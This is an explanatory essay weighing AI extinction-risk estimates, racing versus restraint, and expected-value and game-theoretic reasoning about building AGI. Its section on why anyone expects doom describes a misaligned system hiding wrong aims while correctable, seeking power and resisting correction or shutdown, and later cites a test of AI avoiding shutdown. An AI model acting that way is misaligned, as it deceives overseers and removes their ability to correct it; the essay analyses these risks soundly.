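# Does a high probability of extinction from AI justify not building AGI?

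## The question and the ideas it rests on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system at least as capable as skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. Several companies are trying to build one, and some researchers think that such a system, or the more powerful ones that follow it, will probably kill everyone. Many people who take this danger seriously still reject the seemingly obvious conclusion that a government should refuse to build AGI and stop its companies from building it. Their usual reason is competition with China. They argue that a country that holds back does not end the danger, and lets a rival gain the benefits if the technology turns out to be controllable. The dispute draws on forecasting, decision theory (the study of choice under uncertainty) and game theory (the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose).

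Leopold Aschenbrenner's book-length essay *Situational Awareness*, released on 4 June 2024, makes an influential case for racing. Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI much smarter than people. The essay's chapter on geopolitics, *The Free World Must Prevail*, makes the core argument that superintelligence will give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage, that China is still a serious contender, and that the survival of the free world therefore depends on staying ahead. Aschenbrenner also calls reliable control of much smarter systems an unsolved but solvable problem, and warns that failure "could easily be catastrophic".

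In online arguments about the essay that year, an opponent of the race to build AGI wrote that if China is working on a technology that will end humanity, the United States has no reason to work on it too and could just stop. A defender of racing replied that this follows only if doom is certain, which it clearly isn't. Another opponent answered that a 95 percent risk, though not certainty, is "more than sufficient", and asked why a government would want to build AGI if it thought everyone's survival came down to a coin flip. The defender's reply is the argument that needs an answer. It was that which country builds AGI makes no difference if AI kills everybody, but matters a great deal in the remaining 5 percent of cases, because the country that gets there first will probably dominate the world. The defender concluded that either both countries agree to refrain or each must try to be first,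 and that there is no rational third option.

The two sides in that exchange could agree on the 95 percent figure and still disagree about what a government should do in response.

### Five claims

Someone who says that a high risk of extinction is reason enough not to build AGI is making several claims, and any one of them could be false even if the others are true.

1. The estimate is sound. A figure such as 95 percent has to be the probability of a definite event, within a definite time and under stated conditions, and there have to be decent grounds for it.
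2. A gamble at those odds is a bad one. Imagine a government with no rivals at all. Whether it should build depends on how good success would be, how bad doom would be and what it would lose by waiting.
3. A rival's building does not change that. If another country is likely to end the world anyway, refusing at home removes only the risk that the home project would have added, which might be large or almost nothing.
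4. Refraining does not simply hand the rival the prize. The rival might slow down once nobody is chasing it, or it might finish first and gain much less than domination.
5. Other options exist. A government that does not build can still negotiate, threaten, sabotage or withhold the chips that a rival needs.

The defender of racing challenged the claims about the rival, the prize and the alternatives, but not the estimate. The question about the coin flip relies on the claim that the gamble is a bad one. A government with no competitors would find it very hard to answer. But the question is incomplete for a government that expects a competitor to flip the coin regardless, because refusing may not prevent the flip.

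The case for restraint does not need all five to be true. A government could accept that a rival will build AGI and still refuse to build it, if its own project would make extinction much more likely. A government that puts the risk at only 10 percent could also refuse, if a workable agreement were within reach. A high probability of extinction is therefore not enough on its own to justify either building AGI or refusing to.

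In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) do the same for the opposing view, identifying four assumptions behind the case for racing: AGI is technically feasible soon; whoever controls it while competitors do not will be able to dominate them; a nation's security and prosperity depend on who gains that power; and some other country is already racing or is likely to start. They oppose racing but grant all four assumptions for much of their argument, which makes their description fairer than most opponents' would be. They also point out that supporters usually argue for racing on grounds of national self-interest. The view that a country *morally* ought to race also requires that its victory would be much better for the world than its rival's.

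That distinction matters because part of the disagreement is about values, which no forecast will settle. One such disagreement is over how bad permanent rule by a hostile authoritarian state would be compared with human extinction. Someone who thinks the two are almost equally bad will accept a large risk of extinction to keep the rival from winning, but someone who thinks that life under a bad government is far better than no life, and that bad governments might one day fall, will accept only a much smaller risk.

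### What the terms mean

Writers on AI use the same words for different things, and this alone causes some of their disagreements. Kannegieter (2024) explains in *AI Timelines and National Security* that Aschenbrenner uses "AGI" to mean technology that can automate complex knowledge work at or above the human level. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a stricter definition, under which AGI matches the most competent humans in every cognitive domain and can pursue complex goals on its own over long periods. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human or human organisation at nearly everything. Strategists sometimes narrow this to the capabilities that matter in a contest between states. For example, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, defines superintelligence as exceeding human capabilities "across all strategically important domains".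 Many estimates of extinction risk concern superintelligence. A government that reads them as estimates about AGI may refuse to build something it could have controlled, or may build AGI believing it can stop before superintelligence and find that it cannot.

Doom means human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future. The second could happen without the first if people lived on, even comfortably, in a world where AI systems make every important decision and nobody can take the power back. "Catastrophe" usually means something less severe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use it for anything that kills at least 100 million people or is comparably bad, which humanity could survive and recover from. P(doom), or *q* for short, is the probability of doom given that somebody builds advanced AI.

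An aligned system acts as its developers or users intend, whether or not their intentions are good. If a dictator controls it, it does what the dictator wants. Alignment therefore removes the danger of machines that nobody controls, but not the danger that people will misuse the machines they control. People who fear that a rival will build AGI first mostly fear that the AI will do exactly what the rival orders.

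A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Some people expect AGI to provide such a lead. They argue that it could automate most labour, that large numbers of AI systems working together would speed up science and industry, and that economic and technological superiority would turn into military superiority. Some also expect an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI research, the research produces better AI systems, and a lead of a few months grows into one that nobody can close. If AGI instead brings only a large ordinary advantage, the countries that lose the race can survive the setback, band together against the winner and perhaps catch up.

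Racing means developing AI faster, and somewhat less safely, in order to be first. Restraint means deciding not to build AI above a stated level of capability, either temporarily or permanently. A country that practises restraint can keep AI below that level, such as chess programs and translation software. Choosing that level is hard because nobody knows where the danger begins.

### Why anyone expects doom

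Developers train AI systems rather than writing out their aims directly, so a system may end up pursuing something nobody intended. Its developers may not find out, because a system with the wrong aims can behave well for as long as people are able to correct it. Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more money, computing power and influence, and almost none can be achieved by a system that has been turned off. A capable system with the wrong aims would therefore have reason to gather power and resist correction, whatever those aims were. If it were weaker than its operators, it would fail and they would fix it, but a system much better than people at planning, persuasion and engineering might succeed, leaving them no chance to try again.

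A sceptic can dispute several steps in this argument. Training might produce aims close enough to the intended ones. Ordinary means, such as isolated computers and an off switch, might be enough to control systems only slightly more capable than people, and those systems might then help researchers to control their successors. Bensinger, who works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit known for its warnings of extinction, writes that people expect ruin because of a judgement of probability drawn from many lines of evidence, not "a crisp deductive argument". Such a judgement doesn't depend on any single line of evidence, but it is hard for an outsider to check, and two informed people can weigh the same evidence and reach very different probabilities.

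### Expected value

Suppose that parking costs $4 a day, that the fine for not paying is $60, and that an inspector comes round on one day in twenty. A driver who pays loses $4 for certain. A driver who doesn't pay faces two possible outcomes, and to find the expected value of the gamble the driver multiplies each outcome by its probability and adds the results:

0.05 × (−$60) + 0.95 × $0 = −$3

Over a year of parking, the driver who never pays loses about $3 a day, a dollar less than the driver who always pays. The two choices cost the same when the chance of inspection is 4/60, or about 6.7 percent, and above that it is cheaper to pay. If the fine rises to $600, the break-even chance falls to about 0.67 percent, so paying is cheaper even if an inspector comes only one day in a hundred.

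A probability of extinction therefore can't settle whether to build AGI by itself, because the answer also depends on how good or bad each outcome would be. Both the claim that "95 percent is more than sufficient" and the reply that the other 5 percent matters greatly rest on unstated assumptions about the size of those outcomes.

Expected value is easier to justify and calculate for parking than for extinction, for two reasons. First, the driver parks every day, so the average is close to what the driver actually pays over time, whereas humanity can lose everything only once. Decision theorists also have arguments for using expected value in single gambles, but those arguments do not rest on averages, and some people doubt that they apply to a loss from which nobody recovers. Second, the outcomes of the parking gamble are already in dollars. To do the same calculation for extinction, a person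 has to put survival, freedom and the lives of future people on one scale, and no market or experiment provides the numbers.

### Payoff tables, best responses and equilibrium

A rival, unlike the inspector in the parking example, reacts to what the other side does. Game theorists describe such cases with a payoff table, which lists what each side gets from every combination of choices.

Two bakeries on the same street, North and South, are each deciding whether to open on Sundays. People in the neighbourhood buy the same amount of bread each week however many days the shops are open. Opening on Sunday costs a bakery $100 in wages. If only one opens, it draws customers worth $200 a week away from the other. If both open, neither gains customers. In the table, North's payoff comes first, and all figures are relative to a week in which both stay closed.

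| | South stays closed | South opens |
|---|---|---|
| **North stays closed** | 0, 0 | −$200, +$100 |
| **North opens** | +$100, −$200 | −$100, −$100 |

A side's best response is the choice that gives it the most, taking the other side's choice as fixed. If South stays closed, North earns $100 by opening and nothing by staying closed. If South opens, North loses $100 by opening and $200 by staying closed. North therefore does better by opening in either case, and so does South. An equilibrium is a pair of choices that are best responses to each other, so neither side can gain by changing only its own choice. The only equilibrium here is for both bakeries to open, and each then loses $100 a week. Both owners would prefer that both shops stay closed on Sunday, but neither can bring that about alone.

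So an equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it, even when each owner acts sensibly. Changing the payoffs does help. Suppose the owners sign a pact under which a bakery that opens on Sunday pays $150 to charity. A bakery that opens alone now loses $50, and if both open, each loses $250. North's best response is now to stay closed whether or not South opens. Even if South opens, North loses $200 by staying closed, compared with $250 by opening. In the new equilibrium both bakeries stay closed, which is what both owners wanted. The pact works because the penalty is larger than the gain from cheating, and because anyone walking down the street can see whether a bakery is open.

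If Sunday wages rose from $100 to $250, the figures would be the same without any pact. The owners would then stay closed out of self-interest, provided they knew what opening cost them. An owner who still believed wages were $100 would open, lose money, and take customers from the other bakery.

If North is unsure what South will do, it multiplies the payoffs in each column by the probability it gives to that choice by South, then compares the expected values of its own options. This doesn't change North's best choice with either set of figures above, because the same choice is better in both columns. In other games, North's best choice depends on whether South is open or closed, so North has to act on how likely it thinks each is.

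## What estimates of extinction risk measure

Estimates of the chance that AI ends in disaster range from less than 1 percent to near-certainty, with experienced researchers at both ends. The estimates differ partly because people disagree about AI and partly because they are answering different questions. A government that misunderstands which question an estimate answers can make a bad decision even when the estimate is good.

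### From near-certainty to less than 1 percent

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, are at the top of the range. Their 2025 book is titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Yudkowsky refuses to soften that claim into a percentage, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). The claim applies only if somebody builds superhuman AI with present methods. Yudkowsky and Soares can be nearly certain of it and still hope that humanity survives, because they hope nobody will build such a system.

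Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute, puts the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 percent (Irving 2026). He gives this estimate, which he says is not precise, in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, an essay that TIME published on 3 October. It reflects several basic debates about AI and its safety that are still open, and he doubts that anyone will settle them before it is too late to change course. The estimate depends on how he thinks these open questions combine, as well as on how unsure he is about each. Suppose that three independent questions are each an even bet. If disaster requires all three to go badly, its probability is 12.5 percent. If any one of them is enough, the probability is 87.5 percent.

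Nikola Jurkovic gave similar odds in an open letter on Thanksgiving Day 2026, titled *A Warning About AI to My Loved Ones*. He works at METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities. *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the letter's central sentence, which likens humanity's chance of being "destroyed or disempowered" by the end of 2030 to a coin toss, "absent a substantial deliberate slowdown of frontier AI development". The letter also gives a 5 to 20 percent chance that people will be unable to celebrate the holidays at the end of 2027, because either AI has taken over or something has badly disrupted everyday life. These are Jurkovic's personal judgements, and he has acknowledged that he sees more risk than many of his peers do.

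Several well-known estimates fall between 10 and 25 percent. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate". He added that nobody knows how to estimate it, and International Business Times also quotes him calling such numbers wild guesses. In 2024 he had said that his own estimate was above 50 percent, but that he usually gave 10 to 20 percent out of respect for colleagues who thought the danger was smaller. An average of experts' published estimates may therefore include numbers that the experts had already adjusted toward their colleagues' views.

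In the same week as Hinton's BBC interview, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. He was replying publicly to Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned in protest. Hubinger considered present chatbots a low extinction risk but worried about superintelligence emerging from AI systems that improve themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave 10 to 25 percent in a 2023 interview. His estimate was for a much wider event, something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation, whether through uncontrolled AI, misuse, conflict between states or society's failure to cope.

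Surveys of larger groups give lower estimates. In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was 5 percent. The mean was about 16 percent because a minority gave very high numbers. Other respondents answered a narrower question, about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control advanced AI, and their median was 10 percent. The narrower outcome cannot be more likely than the broader one, so the survey's wording alone seems to have doubled the median.

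The lowest group estimates come from superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting political and economic events. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on long-term risks between June and October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 percent, while the median AI expert put it at 3 percent.

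Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest, reached a low figure by a different route. Bates broke the path to catastrophe into a chain of conditional probabilities and allowed for uncertainty spanning several orders of magnitude. His best estimate of the risk from AGI that escapes control was about 1.6 percent, and he thought it more likely than not that the true risk was below 3 percent. He also warned that averages mislead when uncertainty is so wide. But expected value needs the average. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the risk is 1 percent, and a 40 percent chance that it is 50 percent. The risk is then probably below 3 percent, and yet the overall chance of catastrophe is

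0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 50% = 20.6%

A government facing those odds would make a serious mistake if it planned only for the likelier case.

| Who | Figure | Outcome | By when | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Near-certain | Everyone dies | No date | Someone builds superhuman AI with present methods |
| Irving, 2026 | About 50% | Everyone dies | No date, but the next 2 to 10 years decide it | None |
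| Jurkovic, 2026 | About 50% | Humanity destroyed or disempowered | End of 2030 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Amodei, 2023 | 10–25% | Catastrophe on the scale of civilisation | No date | None |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Over 10% | All humans die | Within a decade | None |
| Hinton, 2026 | 10% | All humans die | Within a decade | None |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | 5% (median) | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | No date | None |
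| AI experts, 2022 tournament | 3% (median) | Extinction | 2100 | None |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | 0.38% (median) | Extinction | 2100 | None |

### Outcome, date and condition

Irving and Jurkovic both give estimates of 50 percent, but they are estimating different things, so one could be right and the other badly wrong. Irving's estimate is the probability that everyone dies, at any date, after allowing for whatever people do about it. Jurkovic's also includes futures in which people survive but lose power, covers only the period up to 2030, and assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

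One person can give very different estimates without contradicting himself. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave at least three in November 2026, speaking only for himself. In the lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he defined an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and decide what happens on Earth, and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He said the chance of a takeover would be something like a coin flip if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hoped the real chance was much lower, because he did not expect them to go quite that fast.

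On a podcast shortly afterwards, Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover within the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano thought the risk significantly higher if developers raced ahead without precautions. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, quotes him giving maybe a 20% chance that, within a year, AI stops a person from living normally, through death, enslavement or collateral damage. The 20% estimate is higher than the 10% because it covers more outcomes, and the coin flip is higher still because it assumes the most reckless course.

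Such figures should be combined with care because they can rest on different assumptions. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, the podcast host's summary of the interview, gives a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence within a year if nothing slows development. The 10 percent chance of takeover, however, allows for some caution by developers. Dividing the 10 percent by the 1 in 3 therefore does not show that superintelligence, once built, would have a 30 percent chance of taking over.

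People who repeat an estimate also drop or change its conditions and dates. Wilkins begins by suggesting that a coin toss may be the best odds of averting a takeover "over the next year or so", although Christiano tied the coin flip to the fastest possible development and said that much of the risk lay further out. The headline of Deccan Chronicle's *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026) gives Jurkovic's number and date but omits his condition. The summary above Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* changes Hubinger's "within the next decade" to "this decade", which brings the deadline forward by about six years. These slips matter more now that the estimates reach a wide public. Fortune (2026) described the exchange between Coxon and Hubinger as the first AI warning to go truly mainstream.

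The outcome is often the vaguest part of a risk estimate. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asks which outcomes could possibly be as bad as extinction, and complains that people who use the phrase "similarly bad outcomes" never say. The estimate depends on which outcomes they include. If a takeover has a 50 percent chance, and 40 percent of takeovers would kill everyone, then extinction has a 20 percent chance and survival under AI rule has a 30 percent chance. Both count as doom in the sense defined earlier, but a government that considers survival under AI rule much less bad should not assign them the same value.

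Benthall also points out that in many of these stories a virus or a nuclear weapon does the killing, and AI only makes it cheaper or more likely. If somebody would have designed the same virus a little later without AI, AI has brought the danger forward but has not created all of it. An estimate of how likely people are to die *by means of* AI can therefore exceed the danger that giving up AI would remove.

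The condition in Jurkovic's sentence has the most direct bearing on policy. His 50 percent describes a world that does not deliberately slow down. It becomes a forecast only when someone adds the probability of a slowdown, and it becomes an argument for slowing down only when someone adds the risk that would remain afterwards. Suppose one reader accepts his figure, gives a slowdown a 40 percent chance and thinks that it would cut the risk by 2030 to 10 percent. This reader's forecast of doom is

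0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10% = 34%

and a slowdown is worth 40 percentage points of safety. Another reader accepts the same 50 percent but expects a slowdown to lower it only to 40, perhaps because secret projects would continue. For that reader a slowdown is worth 10 points. Jurkovic himself calls for strict international rules to slow the race, so he presumably expects a large benefit, but his coin toss is not evidence of one.

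### Thirty, fifty and five percent

Suppose an adviser to the US government thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the United States and China both build advanced AI, and a 40 percent chance that they agree not to and nobody builds it. She puts the probability of doom from AI at 50 percent if both build it and zero if nobody does. She does not expect the United States to drop out while China builds alone, but she puts the probability of doom in that case at 45 percent, because a country without a competitor would have less reason to cut corners.

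Her *conditional* risk, the chance of doom if advanced AI is built, is 50%. Her *unconditional* risk, the chance that doom happens at all, is 30%, because she puts the chance that advanced AI is built at 60%. The *added* risk of an American project, given that China builds anyway, is 5 percentage points, because the project raises the chance of doom from 45% to 50%. If a journalist asked for her p(doom), she could honestly give any of these numbers.

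The 30 percent is useful to people who cannot influence the outcome. A family might use it to decide how much to save for old age, and a ministry might use it to compare AI with pandemics when dividing a research budget. But it is the wrong figure for deciding whether to build AGI, because it already depends partly on a guess about what the government will decide. If the adviser learned that both governments had irrevocably committed to building, her estimate would rise from 30 to 50 percent, even though she had learned nothing new about AI.

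The 50 percent figure applies to a decision that covers everyone, such as one made by a world government or by American and Chinese negotiators considering a ban that both sides would keep. Such a ban would lower the risk from 50 percent to zero. The 5-point figure applies to what the United States should do alone if China will build AGI regardless. It depends on the adviser's guess about how carefully China would work without a competitor, and it would understate the benefit of refusing if an American withdrawal made China more likely to stop.

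In the online argument over Aschenbrenner's essay, the opponent who asked about the coin flip was using a conditional figure, while the defender of racing needed a figure for the added risk. The adviser could tell both that they were right about their own figures, but they would still disagree about whether China's decision was fixed.

Most of the figures in the table are unconditional, so they probably understate *q*, which assumes that AGI is built. Hubinger's 10 percent estimate allows for the possibility that superintelligence does not arrive within a decade. If he gave its arrival an even chance, and expected extinction only if it arrived, his conditional estimate would be twice as high. Comparing his unconditional estimate directly with the near-certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares therefore exaggerates the gap between them, although a large gap remains.

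### Whether a government can rely on them

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that governments should not base policy on such figures. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in 2024 in the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology, they consider three ways to justify a probability. The first is to count past cases, as insurers do with car crashes, but there is no record of species that built superintelligence. The second is to calculate it from a theory, as astronomers use physical laws to calculate the chance of an asteroid strike, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI and society. The third is to rely on personal judgement. A good record is a reason to trust a forecaster, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a record on ordinary questions carries over to rare and unprecedented events.

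A forecaster can have an excellent overall score and still be very bad at telling a 1 percent risk from a 0.1 percent risk. A common scoring method penalizes forecasters by the square of the difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. On average, a forecaster who states *f* when the true probability is *p* receives an extra penalty of (*f* − *p*)². Saying 50 percent about events with a 60 percent chance adds 0.01. Saying 1 percent about events with a 0.1 percent chance adds only 0.000081, less than a hundredth as much, even though the estimate is ten times too high. This problem mainly undermines very low estimates. It matters less for a choice between 10 and 50 percent, but forecasts of extinction can't be scored at all, because extinction can happen only once and nobody would be left to score them.

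Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They think that restrictions on AI development fail this test and might even increase the risk. In a longer essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that governments should make reducing uncertainty about AI's risks a policy goal, and should prioritize resilience (society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it) over attempts to stop the technology from spreading.

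People's opinions of the estimates are a poor guide to the policies they support. Many who give estimates concede that the numbers are imprecise. In Christiano and Wiblin's transcript, Christiano says that no quantitative model or reference class supports any of the numbers and that every figure is somebody's subjective opinion, but he still asks for immediate action. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, calls the percentages "absolutely unscientific" in Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech* and thinks the situation is manageable, but he still wants governments to regulate. Amodei's own range for catastrophe reaches 25 percent, but in *The Adolescence of Technology* he wants much stronger measures to wait for stronger evidence of "imminent, concrete danger".

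It is unclear whether self-interest pushes the estimates up or down. Sceptics told AFP, the news agency that produced the Prothom Alo article, that frightening warnings make AI look powerful and worth investing in, at a time when OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. Coxon, by contrast, wrote that executives choose their words to sound sensible in the press, and that he had heard the same people express fear in private.

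Aryeh Englander, who studies methods for assessing AI risk, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in a comment on their essay in the newsletter AI Snake Oil. He argued that if nobody can say how large the risk is, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or would make matters worse. His point was that a government that refuses to estimate the risk still has to permit AI development or restrain it, and permission also needs a justification. He did not conclude that governments should restrict AI. One possible justification for permission is that people should be free to build things until somebody proves them dangerous, but that principle about the burden of proof would need defending even if the probabilities were perfectly reliable.

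A government can also start with the decision and ask how accurate the estimate needs to be. The driver in the parking example should pay whenever the chance of inspection is above about 6.7 percent. A driver who knows only that the chance is between 10 and 50 percent should therefore pay, even though that estimate is very rough. If the range were 2 to 20 percent, the right decision would depend on where in that range the chance lay, so it would be worth finding out more.

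Some decisions about AI are easy because the right answer is the same across the range of risk estimates. Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their training methods until they can protect those methods from theft. The protection, if not the pause, is worth having whether the risk is 1 percent or 95 percent. Whether to build AGI at all is a harder decision, because the right answer for a country without rivals may well change somewhere between a risk of 0.38 percent and near-certainty. Unreliable estimates do the most damage when the right answer depends on which estimate is correct, and those are also the decisions for which a government most wants a number.

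### What happened when the two sides compared notes

If the two sides disagreed because they didn't know each other's arguments, discussion should have reduced the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 and published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It recruited eleven people worried about AI, all specialists, and eleven sceptics, most of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks the participants read background material, debated online and on video calls, and made forecasts. The median sceptic spent about 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant about 31.

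Two groups of forecasters, one concerned about AI and one sceptical of the risk, estimated the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The organisers defined this as extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers, so a future in which people lived comfortably under the rule of machines would not have counted. Over two months of argument, the concerned group's median fell from 25 to 20 percent and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, which left the medians more than a factor of 150 apart.

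The organisers also asked both groups to look for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change people's minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The organisers calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points between the groups by only about 1 point on average. Most of the disagreement was about later events and general outlook. The sceptics tended to expect that change would be slow and that people would adapt, and they wanted strong evidence before believing in something as rare as extinction. The concerned participants thought that introducing agents more capable than people was dangerous enough to shift the burden of proof.

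Events since then have not shown which group to trust. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters gave AI about a 2 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts gave it about 9 percent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more, which is a reason to give less weight to their 0.38 percent estimate. But when the Forecasting Research Institute reviewed the tournament's short-term questions in 2025, it found no clear relationship between participants' accuracy and how much long-term risk they expected.

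The two groups in the 2023 study nearly agreed on one question, which covered the next thousand years and a wider set of harms that included extinction, a major fall in population and very low well-being. The concerned group's median was 40 percent and the sceptics' was 30 percent. Most of the sceptics, then, did not think advanced AI was safe, but they expected the danger to arrive more slowly or to take a form short of extinction. A government that agrees with them has more time to learn before it has to decide whether to build AGI.

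## When a single decision-maker should take the gamble

Suppose one government could decide for the whole world, nobody else could build AGI, and the only choice was to build it or never build it. Real governments have rivals and can also wait. But this simple case lets us test the claim that building AGI is a bad gamble at a 50 or 95 percent chance of extinction, separately from arguments about China.

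### The break-even risk

Let a world in which nobody builds AGI count as zero. *W* is how much better things would be with an AGI that stays under control. *D* is the payoff from doom, a negative number, and |*D*| is its size. At a risk of doom *q*, the expected value of building is

(1 − *q*) × *W* − *q* × |*D*|

Building beats never building when this is above zero, which means that (1 − *q*)*W* must exceed *q*|*D*|. The two options are equally good when *W* − *qW* = *q*|*D*|. Moving the terms that contain *q* to one side gives *W* = *q*(*W* + |*D*|), so the break-even risk is

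*q* = *W* / (*W* + |*D*|)

The break-even chance of inspection in the parking example, 4/60, follows the same rule, with $4 to gain and $56 to lose.

At a 95 percent risk of doom, building AGI makes sense only if success would be at least 19 times as good as doom would be bad. At 50 percent, success must be at least equally good, and at 10 percent, one ninth as good is enough. The requirement rises steeply near certainty, from 9 times at 90 percent to 99 times at 99 percent, so two people who both think doom is very likely can differ by a factor of eleven on how good success must be.

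*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a similar rule, using a model of two competitors racing to deploy AGI. A planner acting for both should deploy only when the value of AGI multiplied by the chance of success is at least the cost of development plus the expected loss from ruin, counting that loss once for each competitor. This reasoning assumes that expected value is the right guide, which people who put precaution or consent first would dispute.

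### What fixes the ratio

Extinction would destroy the future humanity would have had without AGI, so |*D*| is the value of that future. *W* is the improvement that AGI would bring. If the future without AGI is worth 100 units and the future with an aligned AGI is worth 150, then *W* is 50, |*D*| is 100, and the break-even risk is 50/150, or 33 percent. Equivalently, the break-even risk is one minus the ratio of the value without AGI to the value with it.

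| Risk of doom | *W* divided by the size of *D* must be at least | The future with aligned AGI must be worth at least |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1/9 | 1.11 times the future without AGI |
| 50% | 1 | 2 times |
| 95% | 19 | 20 times |

The table assumes that doom means extinction, with a value of zero. If people instead survived under machine rule and had tolerable lives, |*D*| would be smaller and the acceptable risk higher. If they survived in misery, |*D*| would be larger and the acceptable risk lower. Population size alone makes no difference, because doubling the population doubles both what humanity could gain and what it could lose.

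The dangers of a world without AGI increase the risk worth taking to build it. Suppose that humanity has a 20 percent chance of destroying itself some other way, with nuclear weapons or an engineered virus, and that an aligned AGI would remove this danger and change nothing else. The future without AGI is then worth 80 percent of the future with aligned AGI, so building AGI breaks even at a 20 percent risk of extinction. To justify a 95 percent risk on these grounds alone, a government would have to think that humanity had at least a 95 percent chance of destroying itself without AGI.

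Most of the disagreement about the ratio is over how much better life gets as people grow richer, how much longer they might live, and how much weight to give the distant future. Economists have models for all three.

### Faster growth

In his working paper *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) imagines an AI that raises everyone's consumption by 10 percent for each year it runs, but has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. People can switch it off whenever they like and keep the standard of living they have reached. Jones uses these numbers to illustrate the trade-off and calls the risk figures "completely made up".

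To compare extra consumption with a chance of death, Jones has to put a dollar value on a year of life. Estimates for the United States put it at about $250,000, or about six times the roughly $40,000 that the average person consumes in a year. A 1 percent chance of losing every future year is therefore as bad as losing 6 percent of consumption for good. The AI offers 10 percent more consumption in return, so it is worth running for another year.

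The AI eventually stops being worth running. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives, and being alive to enjoy what they already have becomes worth more by comparison. They should switch the AI off when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, because the expected loss from a 1 percent risk of extinction then equals the benefit of the 10 percent gain in consumption. How soon they reach that point depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

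Utility is the economist's measure of how well off people are. If it is logarithmic, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount, whether a person starts out poor or rich. Extra consumption then loses value slowly, so consumption has to rise 55-fold before a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. That takes 40 years, over which the chance of extinction adds up to about 33 percent. People with these preferences should accept a one-in-three chance that everyone dies in return for a two-in-three chance of consuming 55 times as much.

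The gain from this gamble is smaller than it sounds. On Jones's scale, the average American's utility is 6 today and would be 10 after the 55-fold rise. *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie 2026), a draft thesis that builds on Jones's model, calculates that the best use of AI raises expected utility from 6 to 6.7. The gamble also stops being worthwhile if the AI is slightly more dangerous. At a risk of 2 percent a year, the first year's risk is as bad as losing 12 percent of consumption, while the AI raises consumption by only 10 percent, so even people with logarithmic utility should never switch it on.

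Economists use a coefficient of risk aversion to describe how fast extra consumption loses its value. Logarithmic utility has a coefficient of 1. With a coefficient of 2, utility has a ceiling, which is 7 under Jones's figures, only one unit above today's level. A year of life is then worth ten years' consumption once consumption has risen by 57 percent, so people should run the AI for 4.5 years and accept a total risk of 4 percent. With a coefficient of 3, they should run it for 2.4 years and accept a total risk of 2 percent.

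The decision therefore depends heavily on whose preferences count. Jones points out that poor people have more reason than rich people to gamble for higher living standards. In *What point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute, he also warns that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person.

### Infinite wealth and longer lives

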